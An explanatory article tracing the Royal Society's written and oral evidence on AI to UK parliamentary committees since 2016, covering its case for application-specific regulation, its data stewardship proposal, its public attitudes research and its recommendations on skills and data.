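# The Royal Society's evidence to UK parliamentary inquiries on artificial intelligence

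## The Royal Society, select committees and the record of its evidence on AI

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy of science. *The Royal Society, UK*, a directory entry by IAP, an international network of academies, lists about 1,300 Fellows and Foreign Members. Fellows are scientists elected for life by their peers, and they may write FRS after their names. The Society also publishes journals, awards grants and medals, and works on public policy. Its *Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes it as the country's independent scientific academy. It has no formal role in making law, so it informs Parliament about AI by sending evidence to select committees, as a company, charity or private citizen would.

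A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report with recommendations. The Society has given select committees evidence on AI since 2016, by letter, by written submission and through a witness. Most of this evidence concerns how to regulate AI, what the public thinks of it, what data and skills the country needs, and how far off general AI is, meaning AI with the breadth of human cognitive abilities. On regulation, the Society preferred separate rules for each use to a single law.

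### How an inquiry runs

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords appointed a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. On 19 July the committee issued a call for evidence, a public list of questions that anyone may answer, and it received 223 written submissions. A committee publishes each submission it accepts under a reference number, and the Royal Society's is AIC0168. The committee then heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018).

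Witnesses gave oral evidence to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at its invitation. Lord Clement-Jones opened each session with the same short notice, and the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* includes his wording for 28 November 2017. The public could attend, and each session was webcast live. Staff took a verbatim transcript and sent it to witnesses a few days later to check for accuracy. Witnesses could submit further written evidence to clarify a point or add one they had missed.

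Members also visited the AI company DeepMind, met start-ups and academics in Cambridge, and met technology firms at the trade body techUK. The company ASI Data Science taught them to program a neural network, and the National Cyber Security Centre briefed them in private.

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018, and Parliament's entry for the Artificial Intelligence Committee's *Written evidence volume* (2018) is dated two days later. The government responds to such reports in writing but need not accept any of what they recommend. Its response to this one, *AI in the UK* (2018), came out on 28 June. Peers debated the report on 19 November, when Lord Clement-Jones moved that the House "takes note" of it, a form of motion that commits nobody to anything, according to Hansard (2018), the official record of debates. In December 2020 another Lords committee, the Liaison Committee,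 reviewed how far the government had carried out the recommendations and warned it against complacency (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence*, 2020).

Correspondence after an inquiry can last longer than the inquiry itself. In 2023 a Lords committee began an inquiry into large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce and process language. Submissions closed on 5 September 2023. The committee reported and the government responded, but the chair and the minister, Michelle Donelan, were still exchanging letters in May 2024. The chair wrote again that October to the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official. The inquiry's web page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, has the whole sequence.

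### The working group behind the early evidence

The Society's 2016 evidence came out of a project on machine learning, in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Peter Donnelly, a Fellow and professor of statistical science at Oxford, chaired the project. On 27 April 2016 he wrote to Nicola Blackwood MP, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had just begun an inquiry into robotics and AI. Donnelly thought interest in the subject was high partly because DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players the month before.

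His two-page letter, published by the Royal Society (2016), said the project aimed to stimulate debate, raise awareness of machine learning, show what it could do, and highlight the opportunities and challenges. He offered to host a roundtable for the committee and to share "early insights". Much of the rest lists questions the group was still considering: what ethical, social, legal and scientific challenges machine learning presents, how the country can train enough people to use it well, which sectors already feel its effects, and which are missing out and why. The group had also started a public dialogue, a set of structured discussions in which members of the public learn about a technology and give their views. Because the group was partway through its work, the 2016 evidence is tentative in places where the later submissions are firm.

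The group's report, *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example*, appeared on 25 April 2017, almost a year after the letter. The group, whose members came from academia and industry, recommended that the government do more to promote open data standards, improve teaching and training in machine learning at every level of education, fit immigration and industrial policy to the needs of AI developers, and support public dialogue. It favoured a sector-by-sector approach to regulation. The announcement, which the website Robohub published as *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), called for "careful stewardship" over the following ten years so that the benefits would reach everyone in the UK.

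A second report, written jointly with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, followed on 28 June 2017. It dealt with data governance and proposed a new body to oversee the whole field. The Lords appointed their AI committee the next day. The Society therefore had two finished reports to draw on when it answered the call for evidence, whereas Donnelly had only had work in progress.

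### The submissions and the hearings

| Date | Inquiry | Form and reference | Who spoke for the Society | Report of the inquiry, with paragraphs citing the evidence where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2016 | Commons Science and Technology Committee, robotics and AI | Letter to the chair | Peter Donnelly, for the working group | HC 145, 12 October 2016 |
| 24 May 2016 | The same | Oral evidence, HC 145 | Nick Jennings, for the working group | The same |
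| 2017 | Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Written evidence, AIC0168 | No witness | HL Paper 100, 16 April 2018: paragraphs 40, 66, 138, 155 and 161, with a further quotation from the Society in 209 |
| 14 May 2018 | Lords Communications Committee, regulation of the internet | Written response | The Society as a body | HL Paper 299, March 2019 |
| 2023–24 | Lords Communications and Digital Committee, large language models | No submission listed | No witness | HL Paper 54, 2024 |

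Jennings sat on the first panel of the first hearing, with a roboticist from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, a professor representing the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and the chair of Research Councils UK. Blackwood put her opening question to him. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records him answering five of the first eighteen questions, on subjects from the state of the technology to whether anyone can prove that adaptive software is safe. He sometimes spoke in another capacity. Asked how well British industry and government were using AI, he said he would take "a Government angle", since until recently he had been a government chief scientific adviser. The committee still listed him for that answer, as for the others, as a witness for the Royal Society Working Group on Machine Learning.

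The Society submitted only written evidence to the Lords inquiry. The oral evidence volume includes the Alan Turing Institute, IBM, Citizens Advice, Privacy International and many others, but not the Royal Society. The committee therefore did not question the Society in public about its evidence, whereas MPs had questioned Jennings.

The Royal Society's submission of May 2018 went to an inquiry about the internet and was only partly about AI. In it, the Society mainly argued for better governance of data, and also warned against regulating machine learning algorithms as such. *Consultation response* (2018) is the Society's own summary of the submission.

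The last row of the table is easy to get wrong because several bodies have names similar to the Royal Society's. The list of witnesses in the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) includes the Royal Academy of Engineering (LLM0063) and the Royal Statistical Society (LLM0055), but not the Royal Society. The Royal Statistical Society is a professional body for statisticians and data scientists with more than 10,000 members. In *RSS evidence for Communications and Digital Lords Select Committee inquiry* (2023), it asked for a national centre to evaluate AI systems. This was its own proposal, not the Royal Society's. The names in the 2018 report are also easy to confuse. There, "the RSA" (AIC0157) is the Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce, and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter appears as president of the Royal Statistical Society.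 The Royal Society of Edinburgh, Scotland's national academy, is also a separate body.

Evidence from individual Fellows can also be mistaken for the Society's. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist and a Fellow, has given evidence on AI at least three times: to the Lords AI committee in 2017, to the Communications and Digital Committee on large language models in October 2023, and to the Commons Business and Trade Committee in April 2026. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists her as Regius Professor of Computer Science at Southampton, and *Oral evidence* (2026) lists her by name only. A Fellow speaks for the Society only when appearing on its behalf, so none of her evidence at these sessions counts as the Society's.

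### Why a citation does not show influence

The paragraph numbers in the table show that somebody on the committee or its staff read AIC0168 and found it useful. They don't show how useful it was or for what, which depends on the paragraph.

In paragraph 40 the committee quoted the Society's research on public attitudes as background. A footnote to paragraph 66 cites the Society and five other witnesses for the point that public bodies hold valuable data. Paragraph 161 includes the Society's call for more money to train specialists, and in paragraph 209 the committee quoted the Society in support of a minister's view that government contracts can help young companies. In these places the Society was making points that others also made.

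Paragraph 155 looks more promising. Universities usually take a share in companies founded by their researchers, in return for patents and support. The Society argued that this model may suit machine learning badly, because such a company may have no patents to license, only its founders' expertise. The committee quoted this and, in the next paragraph, quoted an investor, David Kelnar of MMC Ventures, who had made much the same argument at a hearing. But the proposal it endorsed, for common university policies on licensing and new companies, came from a review for the government by Dame Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, published in October 2017. The footnote doesn't show whether the Society made the committee care about the problem or supplied a good quotation for a point that members had already accepted.

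Paragraph 138 is slightly more informative. The Society worried that British AI start-ups were selling themselves to foreign companies before reaching their full potential. Eileen Burbidge, chair of Tech City UK, had told the committee the opposite, saying she saw no shortage of capital at any stage. The committee concluded that start-ups lacked the money to grow, which was closer to the Society's view, but it attributed that impression to its visit to Cambridge and the roundtable at techUK.

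The influence of evidence is sometimes easier to see. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence explained in paragraph 62 of its report that it had first considered who owns data, but that experts had persuaded it to consider who controls data instead. The witnesses cited in the footnotes, who include the Information Commissioner, legal and media scholars and the Open Data Institute, had all given oral evidence. None of the six paragraphs that draw on the Society's evidence records a similar change of view.

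A missing citation proves just as little, since members can absorb an argument without crediting it, and they had encountered the Society's arguments elsewhere. In its first chapter, the committee listed five recent reports that it had "sought to build upon". Two of these were the Society's machine learning report and its joint report on data. The committee came closest to crediting the Society with a change in policy in paragraph 80, where it wrote that the government's planned Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation reflected both a Conservative manifesto commitment and the Society's recommendation of a national body for data stewardship. That recommendation came from the joint report, published in June 2017 before the committee existed, so the credit belongs to that report and not to AIC0168.

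## Whether AI should be regulated application by application

In April 2016 Peter Donnelly told MPs that the right policy response to machine learning was "application-specific". His letter, which the Royal Society published, supported this more with examples than with argument. A driverless car turns camera images into driving decisions, while a diagnostic program finds patterns that doctors miss, and policymakers should respond differently to each. The Royal Society argued for this approach in *Machine learning* (2017), where Donnelly's working group opposed any governance structure for machine learning as such. It preferred rules for each use, normally set by the regulator that already oversees the sector.

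The group gave three reasons for regulating by application. First, machine learning algorithms are just computer programs, and it would be odd and intrusive to govern all uses of programming. Second, most uses are uncontroversial. A company that uses machine learning to cut its energy bills, for example, needs no new oversight. Third, where a use raises hard questions, the answers depend on the setting. Transport, medical and financial regulators can each decide better than a general body whether a system in their field must explain itself, when a human should take part in the decision, and whether to hold software to a higher standard than people.

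The best support for the third reason is a case elsewhere in the same report. Researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would suffer complications or die, and it rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk than clinicians expected. These patients did survive more often in the data, but only because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that relied on the model would have treated them less aggressively, which could have harmed them. A general inspector of algorithms could have confirmed that the predictions matched the records and still missed this danger, which is obvious to anyone who knows how hospitals treat asthma.

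The group conceded that legislators wrote the existing laws before anyone had thought of many of these applications, and that some sectors may have no regulator able to cope. It also described without objection a general law, the EU's data protection regulation, which limits fully automated decisions in any sector if they significantly affect a person.

The concession about missing regulators matters most for bias. In the group's example, a firm trains a program on past hiring decisions that favoured men, and the program learns to favour men. Making it ignore a sensitive attribute such as race may not help, because other details, such as an address, can stand in for it. The same problem arises in lending, but lenders have a financial regulator and hiring has no equivalent. Bias that recurs across sectors, including some that nobody supervises closely, is a reason to have at least some rules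 that apply everywhere.

### Shopping and healthcare

The Royal Society put its view most bluntly in May 2018, to a Lords committee that was considering whether to regulate the internet. Its *Submission to the House of Lords Communications Committee inquiry* (2018) opens with the statement that the Society "strongly resists a one-size fits all approach" to governing data and its uses. The example it gives is of two online services, one that recommends things to buy and one that provides healthcare. They bring different benefits and risks and involve different people, so "it would be a mistake" to govern them in the same way.

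The Society did not spell out the details, but they are easy to fill in. A shop suggests products based on what a customer has bought, and the customer can ignore a poor suggestion. A healthcare service might apply similar methods to a patient's symptoms and records, where a poor suggestion can delay treatment and a leak can expose a diagnosis. Doctors and medical regulators have a stake only in the healthcare service. If Parliament set the same requirements for both, it would either burden the shop with a needless demand for clinical proof of accuracy or leave patients with too little protection.

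The Society also thought that centralising data governance would be practically impossible, and that trying might block developments the public would welcome. It took further support from its public dialogue, in which people had found it easier to judge particular applications than abstract principles.

Later in the submission, the Society observed that the personalisation used to suggest songs and purchases also carries risks to autonomy, and it cited the controversy over political campaigns that used data analytics to target particular groups. A technique can therefore move from a trivial use to a serious one without changing much. Rules for each use can still address this if somebody notices the move and a regulator is responsible for the new use, since a retail regulator has no reason to watch elections.

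### One body for data, no single regulator for AI

The Society did think that somebody needed to monitor the whole field, and in June 2017 it and the British Academy had proposed a body to do so. The working group reconciled this with opposing a general framework for machine learning by separating questions about data from questions about trained systems. Data governance settles who may use a data set, for what purpose, in combination with what else, and with which safeguards. Whether the resulting system is safe, reliable or interpretable may depend on the setting.

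Its example was a mortgage lender. A data governance body might approve the use of certain data for lending decisions and check that the lender met the relevant standards. It should not then matter to the body whether the lender used decision trees or neural networks, two methods of machine learning. This division of labour is sound, but the choice of method still matters. As the group noted, neural networks are often more accurate but harder to interpret, and an applicant refused a mortgage may want reasons. Under the Society's scheme, the financial regulator would be responsible for that problem.

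The Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) sets out the principles for the proposed stewardship body. The overarching one was that systems for governing data should promote human flourishing. Under it came four more:

- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make trade-offs transparently, accountably and inclusively;
- seek out good practice and learn from success and failure;
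- enhance existing democratic governance.

The body would "steward, rather than replace" the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the many other organisations involved. The British Academy and Royal Society explained how in a joint reply to a government consultation in 2018. The work involves anticipating problems, monitoring how people use data, building good practice, setting standards, clarifying and enforcing the rules, and providing remedies. The stewardship body would make sure that someone did each of these things. Where it found a gap, it would mainly recommend who should fill it, and do the work itself only if nobody else could.

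The academies did not want their proposed body to have regulatory powers, which might discourage other organisations from engaging with it. They recognised that regulators could ignore a purely advisory body, and suggested that, if experience showed the need, the law could oblige regulators to consult it and take account of its findings. They pointed to the Digital Economy Act 2017, under which certain organisations must consult the Office for National Statistics before changing how they collect data.

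Ottoline Leyser, a Fellow who co-chaired the joint report, explained why existing law was not enough. After speaking to the Lords Science and Technology Committee in November 2017, she wrote to its chair that data protection law covers only personal data, whereas many of the benefits come from linking personal data with other kinds (Leyser, 2017). Regulators were also slow, and grievances about a new technology seemed to have to reach a critical point before anybody clarified the rules.

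Antony Walker of techUK, a member of the joint working group, described a larger role for the body. He said in the launch announcement that people needed "full control" over intelligent machines and that a data stewardship body could avert risks from the development of AI. That is a lot to expect of a body that deals with data and has no power to stop anyone.

### A standing commission, or a general law

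The Commons Science and Technology Committee had already called, in October 2016, for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, hosted by the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. According to *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, the commission would develop principles to govern the technology. The committee thought it was too early for general regulation but wanted scrutiny of the ethical and legal questions to begin at once.

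The case for a commission rests on problems that no single sector can solve. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* devotes several paragraphs to one of them, how to check a system that keeps learning after its release. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, told the MPs that "no clear paths exist" for doing so. The Society's witness, Nick Jennings, agreed that scientists did not know how to do it in general. If that is so, the regulators of cars, medicines and banks all lack the same scientific knowledge, and it makes sense for one expert group to follow the research for all of them.

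At a hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, Jennings also praised the Warnock inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, and the regulator that followed it, as "a good model". He contrasted this with genetically modified crops, where nobody had engaged the public early enough. His comments were more favourable to a special-purpose body than the Society's later evidence, although fertility treatment, unlike AI, is a single field of application. The privacy section of the committee's report quotes Jennings on a different point, that algorithms run on data and that the data needs ethical sourcing and proper consent.

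The Society neither endorsed nor rejected the commission. On the day the MPs reported, a spokesperson pointed to the Society's joint review of data governance with the British Academy and hoped the government would find it useful (Royal Society, 2016). The government replied to the MPs on 16 January 2017 (UK Parliament, *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*). The next day, the review's co-chairs welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise, and again promised recommendations (Royal Society, 2017). That June, they proposed a stewardship body that would have done much of what the MPs wanted from a commission, but for data instead of AI.

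Supporters of a general law worry instead about waiting for the courts. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the same Commons inquiry that courts develop the common law only after something has gone wrong, at great expense and stress to those affected. Its example was a driverless car that causes one harm in order to avoid another, where the manufacturer, the software developer and the owner might all be liable. This is a good argument for legislating early, but it doesn't show that the legislation must cover all AI. The government, for instance, proposed a remedy for cars alone, extending compulsory motor insurance to periods when the vehicle drives itself.

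Lord Holmes, who campaigns for an AI Bill, has a stronger objection. His briefing *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026), launched in the Lords, argues that the current approach leaves the work to regulators who lack the capacity and expertise for it and, it seems, the enforcement tools or incentives. The Society's argument depends on those regulators being competent. The Society showed that a medical regulator is the right body to judge a medical system, but not that the regulator has the staff to do so.

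### What the Lords recommended and what the government set up

In April 2018 the Lords AI committee agreed with the Society, concluding that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate, at least for the time being, and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley (2018). Peers took the same view in their December 2020 follow-up, finding that cross-cutting regulation could not currently meet the challenges, as reproduced in the UK government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). But they also wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to train other regulators in AI by July 2021, so they evidently doubted how ready those regulators were. The government agreed only to look into what training regulators needed.

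The record shows agreement on this question, but not that the Society persuaded anybody, since none of the six paragraphs that draw on AIC0168 deals with how to regulate AI. Other witnesses also had views on regulation, and Cooley told its readers that the committee had adopted the firm's own evidence on the wider legal framework.

The Society's influence is better documented for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the advisory body that the Chancellor announced in the November 2017 Budget. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's consultation paper on its role, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), says that the Centre evolved from a manifesto commitment and "a number of wider calls" for such a body. A footnote cites the academies' joint report, with page numbers, as one of those calls, and an annex acknowledges that this report and the Society's machine learning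 report helped to shape the case for the Centre.

The same footnote shows that the academies were not first. It also cites the Conservative manifesto of May 2017, published a month before the joint report, and earlier work by the Commons Science and Technology Committee and the Royal Statistical Society. The academies added a detailed design and good timing. Research Professional News reported that the digital minister, Matt Hancock, backed an advisory body on BBC radio within a day of their report's publication.

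The department's wording also resembles Leyser's. Leyser had written that governance should focus on the uses of data-driven technologies, "not the technologies themselves". Seven months later the department used the same four words when it wrote that the applications often need governing. It gave no source for the sentence, and many people were saying much the same by then, so the shared wording is at most weak evidence that Leyser influenced it.

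The department's response to the consultation, published in November 2018 under the same title, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), made only limited changes to its proposals. As the academies had planned, the Centre could advise regulators but not regulate. It was less independent than they had wanted, because the chair, Roger Taylor, would answer to the Secretary of State and agree each year's work programme with him. Its first projects were on bias in algorithmic decisions and on how companies use data to shape what people see online.

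The academies had also asked for a lasting body. The government set the Centre up on an interim basis and intended to establish it in law, but in February 2021 ministers were still considering its functions. In February 2024, when it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

### The Commons inquiry of 2022–24

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject in October 2022 with an inquiry into the governance of AI. By then, large companies were making the Society's argument. At a February 2023 hearing, which the committee published in full, Hugh Milward of Microsoft said he would regulate the use of AI rather than the AI itself. Adrian Joseph of BT praised the government for taking a sector-specific approach and avoiding heavy regulation.

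Milward also described companies like his as making "Lego blocks" that other businesses build into their own products. This makes application-specific regulation harder, because rules that apply only to the finished product fall much more on the hospital or bank using it than on the company that made the component. The hospital or bank may know little about how that component works. The problem hardly arose with the Society's typical case in 2017, a system trained for one task.

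Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and Fellow of the Royal Society, gave evidence later that day alongside Dame Wendy Hall. He appeared on the witness list under his two Oxford posts, with no mention of the Society, so he was speaking for himself and not on its behalf.

In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles, without creating a new law or regulator. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute told a UK parliamentary hearing that the paper's real contrast was between existing regulators and something new, not between sector-specific and cross-sector regulation. His point is sound, since the Information Commissioner's Office already works across every sector. The member questioning him said that politicians in both main parties had asked who would hold a new "super regulator" to account.

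The committee's August 2023 interim report listed twelve challenges for AI governance: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, access to data, access to computing power, the opacity of "black box" systems, open-source code, intellectual property, liability, employment, international coordination and existential risk. Some of these suit existing regulators, such as privacy, which the Information Commissioner covers. But no sector regulator is responsible for access to computing power or for existential risk, and rules for particular applications would do little to address either. The MPs wanted a tightly focused AI Bill in that autumn's King's Speech, but the government did not include one.

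The renamed House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, on 28 May 2024, during a general election campaign. The committee said the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators, existing law and companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. This kept the sector-led approach as the default but made it conditional on results. The MPs also judged the £10 million that ministers had promised regulators for AI work clearly insufficient, a doubt about capacity that Lord Holmes later pressed.

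### UK regulation in 2026

Before winning the election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but in office it kept its predecessors' general approach. In November 2025 a peer called for a cross-sector Bill, citing a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 72% of respondents said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that AI "is already regulated" and that the UK regulates it according to context (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). She also mentioned a proposed AI growth lab, in which regulators from all sectors could collaborate.

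On 4 June 2026 peers debated whether there was a case for a cross-sector AI Bill. The peer who opened the debate argued that there was and, in the text published by Westminster Brief, described the government's approach as largely "wait-and-see", voluntary and domain-specific. Existing regulators still handled most AI regulation by applying existing law.

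## What the public thinks of AI, and what data and skills the UK needs

Before 2016, pollsters had asked the British public about robots and personal data, but hardly at all about machine learning. The Royal Society commissioned the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what people thought of it, and summarised the results for the Lords in its 2017 evidence. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) gives the full findings from a survey and a public dialogue.

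Interviewers surveyed 978 people aged 15 and over at home between 22 January and 8 February 2016, and the company weighted the answers to match the population. The sample covered Great Britain but not Northern Ireland, although the Royal Society later described it as representative of the UK public.

For the dialogue, 28 people in London and 27 in Birmingham each attended sessions on a Friday evening and a Saturday in March 2016. Another 18 people took part in evening groups in Oxford and Huddersfield. Ipsos MORI chose the Oxford group because its members were comfortable with technology, and the Huddersfield group because its members relied on public services. Members of the Society's working group joined the discussions, which covered eight kinds of use, from cancer screening to computer-written poetry.

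### Awareness and attitudes in 2016

Only 9% of those surveyed had heard the term "machine learning", but 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses that interviewers described. Opinions of the eight uses varied widely.

| Use | Had heard of it | Benefits outweigh risks | Risks outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 76% | 54% | 13% |
| Driverless vehicles | 75% | 27% | 45% |
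| Facial recognition on CCTV to catch criminals | 73% | 61% | 15% |
| Adverts and websites chosen from browsing habits | 66% | 24% | 28% |
| Analysis of medical records to help diagnosis | 47% | 40% | 30% |
| Military robots that make their own decisions | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| Robots that help to care for people at home | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| Computers that invest in the stock market | 30% | 18% | 41% |

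The Lords also reported that 3% of people said they knew a great deal or a fair amount about machine learning. Interviewers asked that question only of the 94 people who had heard the term, and about 30 of them gave one of those answers. This is good evidence that very few people felt well informed, but 30 people are too few to compare groups.

On machine learning in general, 29% thought the benefits outweighed the risks, 29% thought the risks outweighed the benefits and 36% thought they were equal. The public was more positive about science as a whole in a 2014 survey, in which 55% thought its benefits were greater than its harms.

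The survey also included a small experiment. Half the sample imagined a computer investing their retirement savings without anyone's approval, and 24% were comfortable with that. The other half imagined the same computer with an adviser who approved each investment, and 34% were comfortable. A ten-point gap between groups of 489 is unlikely to be chance, so human involvement mattered to people. But most of the second group were still uncomfortable, which suggests that human approval isn't enough to reassure most people.

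### How people judged each use

In the workshops, people cared little about how the algorithms worked and a good deal about who was using them and why. In the evidence that the Lords quoted, the Society listed the tests they applied:

- the intention of whoever was using the technology;
- who would benefit, with less support for uses that served only private interests;
- whether machine learning was necessary, which nobody could see in the case of poetry;
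- whether the use felt clearly inappropriate, as when a robot would replace human company for an older person;
- whether a human took part in the decision;
- how accurate the system was, and what an error would cost.

The last test explains why people were relaxed about film recommendations but wanted driverless cars to pass trials on icy roads and in heavy rain.

Workshop research like this can show why people hold a view and what might change it, but not how many people share it. Ipsos MORI called the workshop findings "illustrative, rather than statistically reliable". The company also mostly left out some large subjects, including employment and automated decisions by government, though participants brought up the threat to jobs anyway.

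The Society mainly concluded that the public has no single view of machine learning, because attitudes depend on the use. It later cited the dialogue in its case against uniform rules. The workshops were likely to lead to this conclusion because participants spent most of their time on case studies. Ipsos MORI gave this as part of the reason participants found regulation hard to discuss. The survey supports the conclusion better, because interviewers asked the same question about all eight uses and got very different answers. But people can judge uses differently and still want one body to oversee them all. For example, a participant in Huddersfield wondered whether there was a body "just looking at this sort of thing".

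### Embryos and genetically modified crops

Nick Jennings told MPs about the research in May 2016, two months after the workshops. He said it would show what people understood, what they saw as the key issues and how far they would let machines decide for them. He then contrasted the Warnock inquiry on embryo research with the handling of genetically modified crops.

According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee transcript, Jennings thought the more general forms of AI were a long way off. He still concluded that engagement on AI had to "start now", so that people would have the facts while they were forming their opinions.

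The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't isolate the effect of engagement. Warnock's inquiry led to a law and a regulator that could refuse licences, and people may have accepted embryo research because of those safeguards rather than because they were consulted early. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also explained the trouble with GM crops differently. It said that companies and researchers had struggled to explain what consumers would gain, and that people came to believe large corporations would gain most. If that is right, an earlier conversation would have exposed the problem without solving it. The committee wanted businesses to pass on the benefits of AI through new products and cheaper, better services. This fits the workshops, where people kept asking who would benefit.

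### Whether engagement should build trust

Witnesses to the Lords inquiry disagreed about what public engagement was for. Many AI researchers thought the public viewed AI too negatively, and mainly blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting. They feared a backlash like the one against GM crops. Some witnesses, including Innovate UK, therefore thought the purpose of engagement was to build trust and prevent such a backlash.

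Others, including Sir David Spiegelhalter and Julian Huppert, objected that some applications would not deserve trust. A system might be designed to mislead its users, for example, and people would then need the skills to judge it for themselves. David Edgerton, a historian at King's College London, urged Parliament and the government to offer the public choices rather than try to make people embrace changes "dictated from above".

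Opinions also differed on who had misled the public. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. But Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič blamed research scientists who exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. Spiegelhalter asked why researchers were not working with the media to get better stories published.

The Society's research gives only limited support to the argument that public trust in AI needs building. Views on the risks and benefits were evenly split, which doesn't suggest that the public is hostile. Of the people who had heard of at least one use, 75% had heard about it from mainstream media and only 21% from entertainment such as films, books and games, though people may not notice what they have learned from films.

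The workshops support the objectors on one point, because participants tended to assume that nobody would use an algorithm that didn't work. One in Birmingham said, "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot." Passengers can rely on pilots because pilots need a licence, but many uses of machine learning had no comparable check. Participants needed a way to tell good systems from bad ones more than they needed greater trust in algorithms.

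The Society's position was between the two camps. The aims of its machine learning project included raising awareness of the technology and helping to ensure that public views informed policy. In its summary of the dialogue, the Society hoped to create the conditions for "rapid and safe delivery" of the benefits. It wrote that advances in research on verification, robustness and how people interact with machines could increase public confidence. It clearly wanted people to accept machine learning, but expected them to do so because the systems had improved. The committee did not cite the Society for either side of the dispute.

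The committee's conclusion also drew on both sides. It said the government should not promote an "entirely positive view" of AI, but should build public confidence in how to use it and explain the risks. It added that many people would be unable or unwilling to deal with AI in the abstract and should not have to. Instead, it said, companies should tell people at the relevant point when AI is helping to make a significant or sensitive decision about them. The committee asked industry to set up a voluntary scheme for this through a planned AI Council.

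That is close to what the Society had learned about how people think, but participants in the dialogue wanted more than a notice. The Oxford group discussed a mortgage applicant rejected by an algorithm, and wanted the lender to say which criteria the applicant had failed. A Birmingham group worried that, without such reasons, a fault in the system could keep denying people unfairly without anyone noticing.

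### Attitudes since 2017

BCS, the professional body for information technology, later reported that the public had little trust in decisions that algorithms make about people, whether or not those algorithms use AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that specific regulation would reassure 72% of respondents, but a similar figure from a 2016 Ipsos MORI survey is not a reliable baseline for support for regulation. That survey reported that 71% wanted the government to play some role in developing machine learning, combining 37% who wanted private development under rules with 34% who wanted public funding for research. Respondents had to choose one statement, so anyone who wanted both was counted in only one group.

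Another reason its awareness figures are dated is that the eight uses did not include chatbots that write essays or computer code. When the interviews took place, the public knew AI mainly from the news, shopping recommendations and voice assistants.

### Data, education and visas

Before the Lords committee reported, ministers had heard much of what the Society's 2017 report asked for on data, education and immigration. The Society contributed to the Hall–Pesenti review of the AI industry, which was published in October 2017. The Royal Society's *Response to 'Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK'* (2017) welcomed the review as consistent with several of the Society's recommendations. The government replied to the review in its Industrial Strategy white paper of 27 November, which made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges" for the country.

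The Society wanted the government to promote open data standards, which are agreed formats that let a program combine records from different organisations without anyone reworking them first. These standards matter because machine learning systems need many examples to learn from.

Participants in the dialogue strongly disliked organisations passing their data to third parties, except for research or education by bodies such as universities and charities. One feared that supermarket loyalty-card records might reach a doctor and then an insurer. Common formats for health records could meet resistance because they make this kind of sharing easier, a problem that does not arise with weather readings or bus timetables.

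The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence treated open data as established but no longer enough. It called for data portability, which lets people move their data from one company to another, and for data trusts, in which organisations share data on agreed terms. It also wanted the government and the competition regulator to review whether large technology companies were monopolising data.

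In its 2021 reply to the peers' follow-up report, the UK government cited advice from its advisers on the AI Council to make more public sector data safely and securely available. The Society's report had called for much the same thing nearly four years earlier. The reply also mentioned a study of how people talk about data, by the Open Data Institute with the RSA, which found that people lacked the vocabulary to describe which uses of their data worried them.

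The Society asked for digital skills at every level, from school to the workplace, and did not want gender to limit anyone's opportunities. Its survey gave some reason for concern, since 14% of men but only 4% of women had heard of machine learning. The Royal Society's *Artificial Intelligence and ethics* notes that the Society also wanted the teaching to include ethics.

The Lords made very similar recommendations. They wanted proper resources for the computing curriculum, support for its teachers and a basic understanding of AI for every child. They also wanted the ethical design and use of technology to be an integral part of the curriculum. The Society had asked for more money for specialists, and the Lords proposed a PhD scheme with costs shared by the private sector. They also called for greater diversity among AI specialists, partly to make systems less likely to treat some groups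 unfairly.

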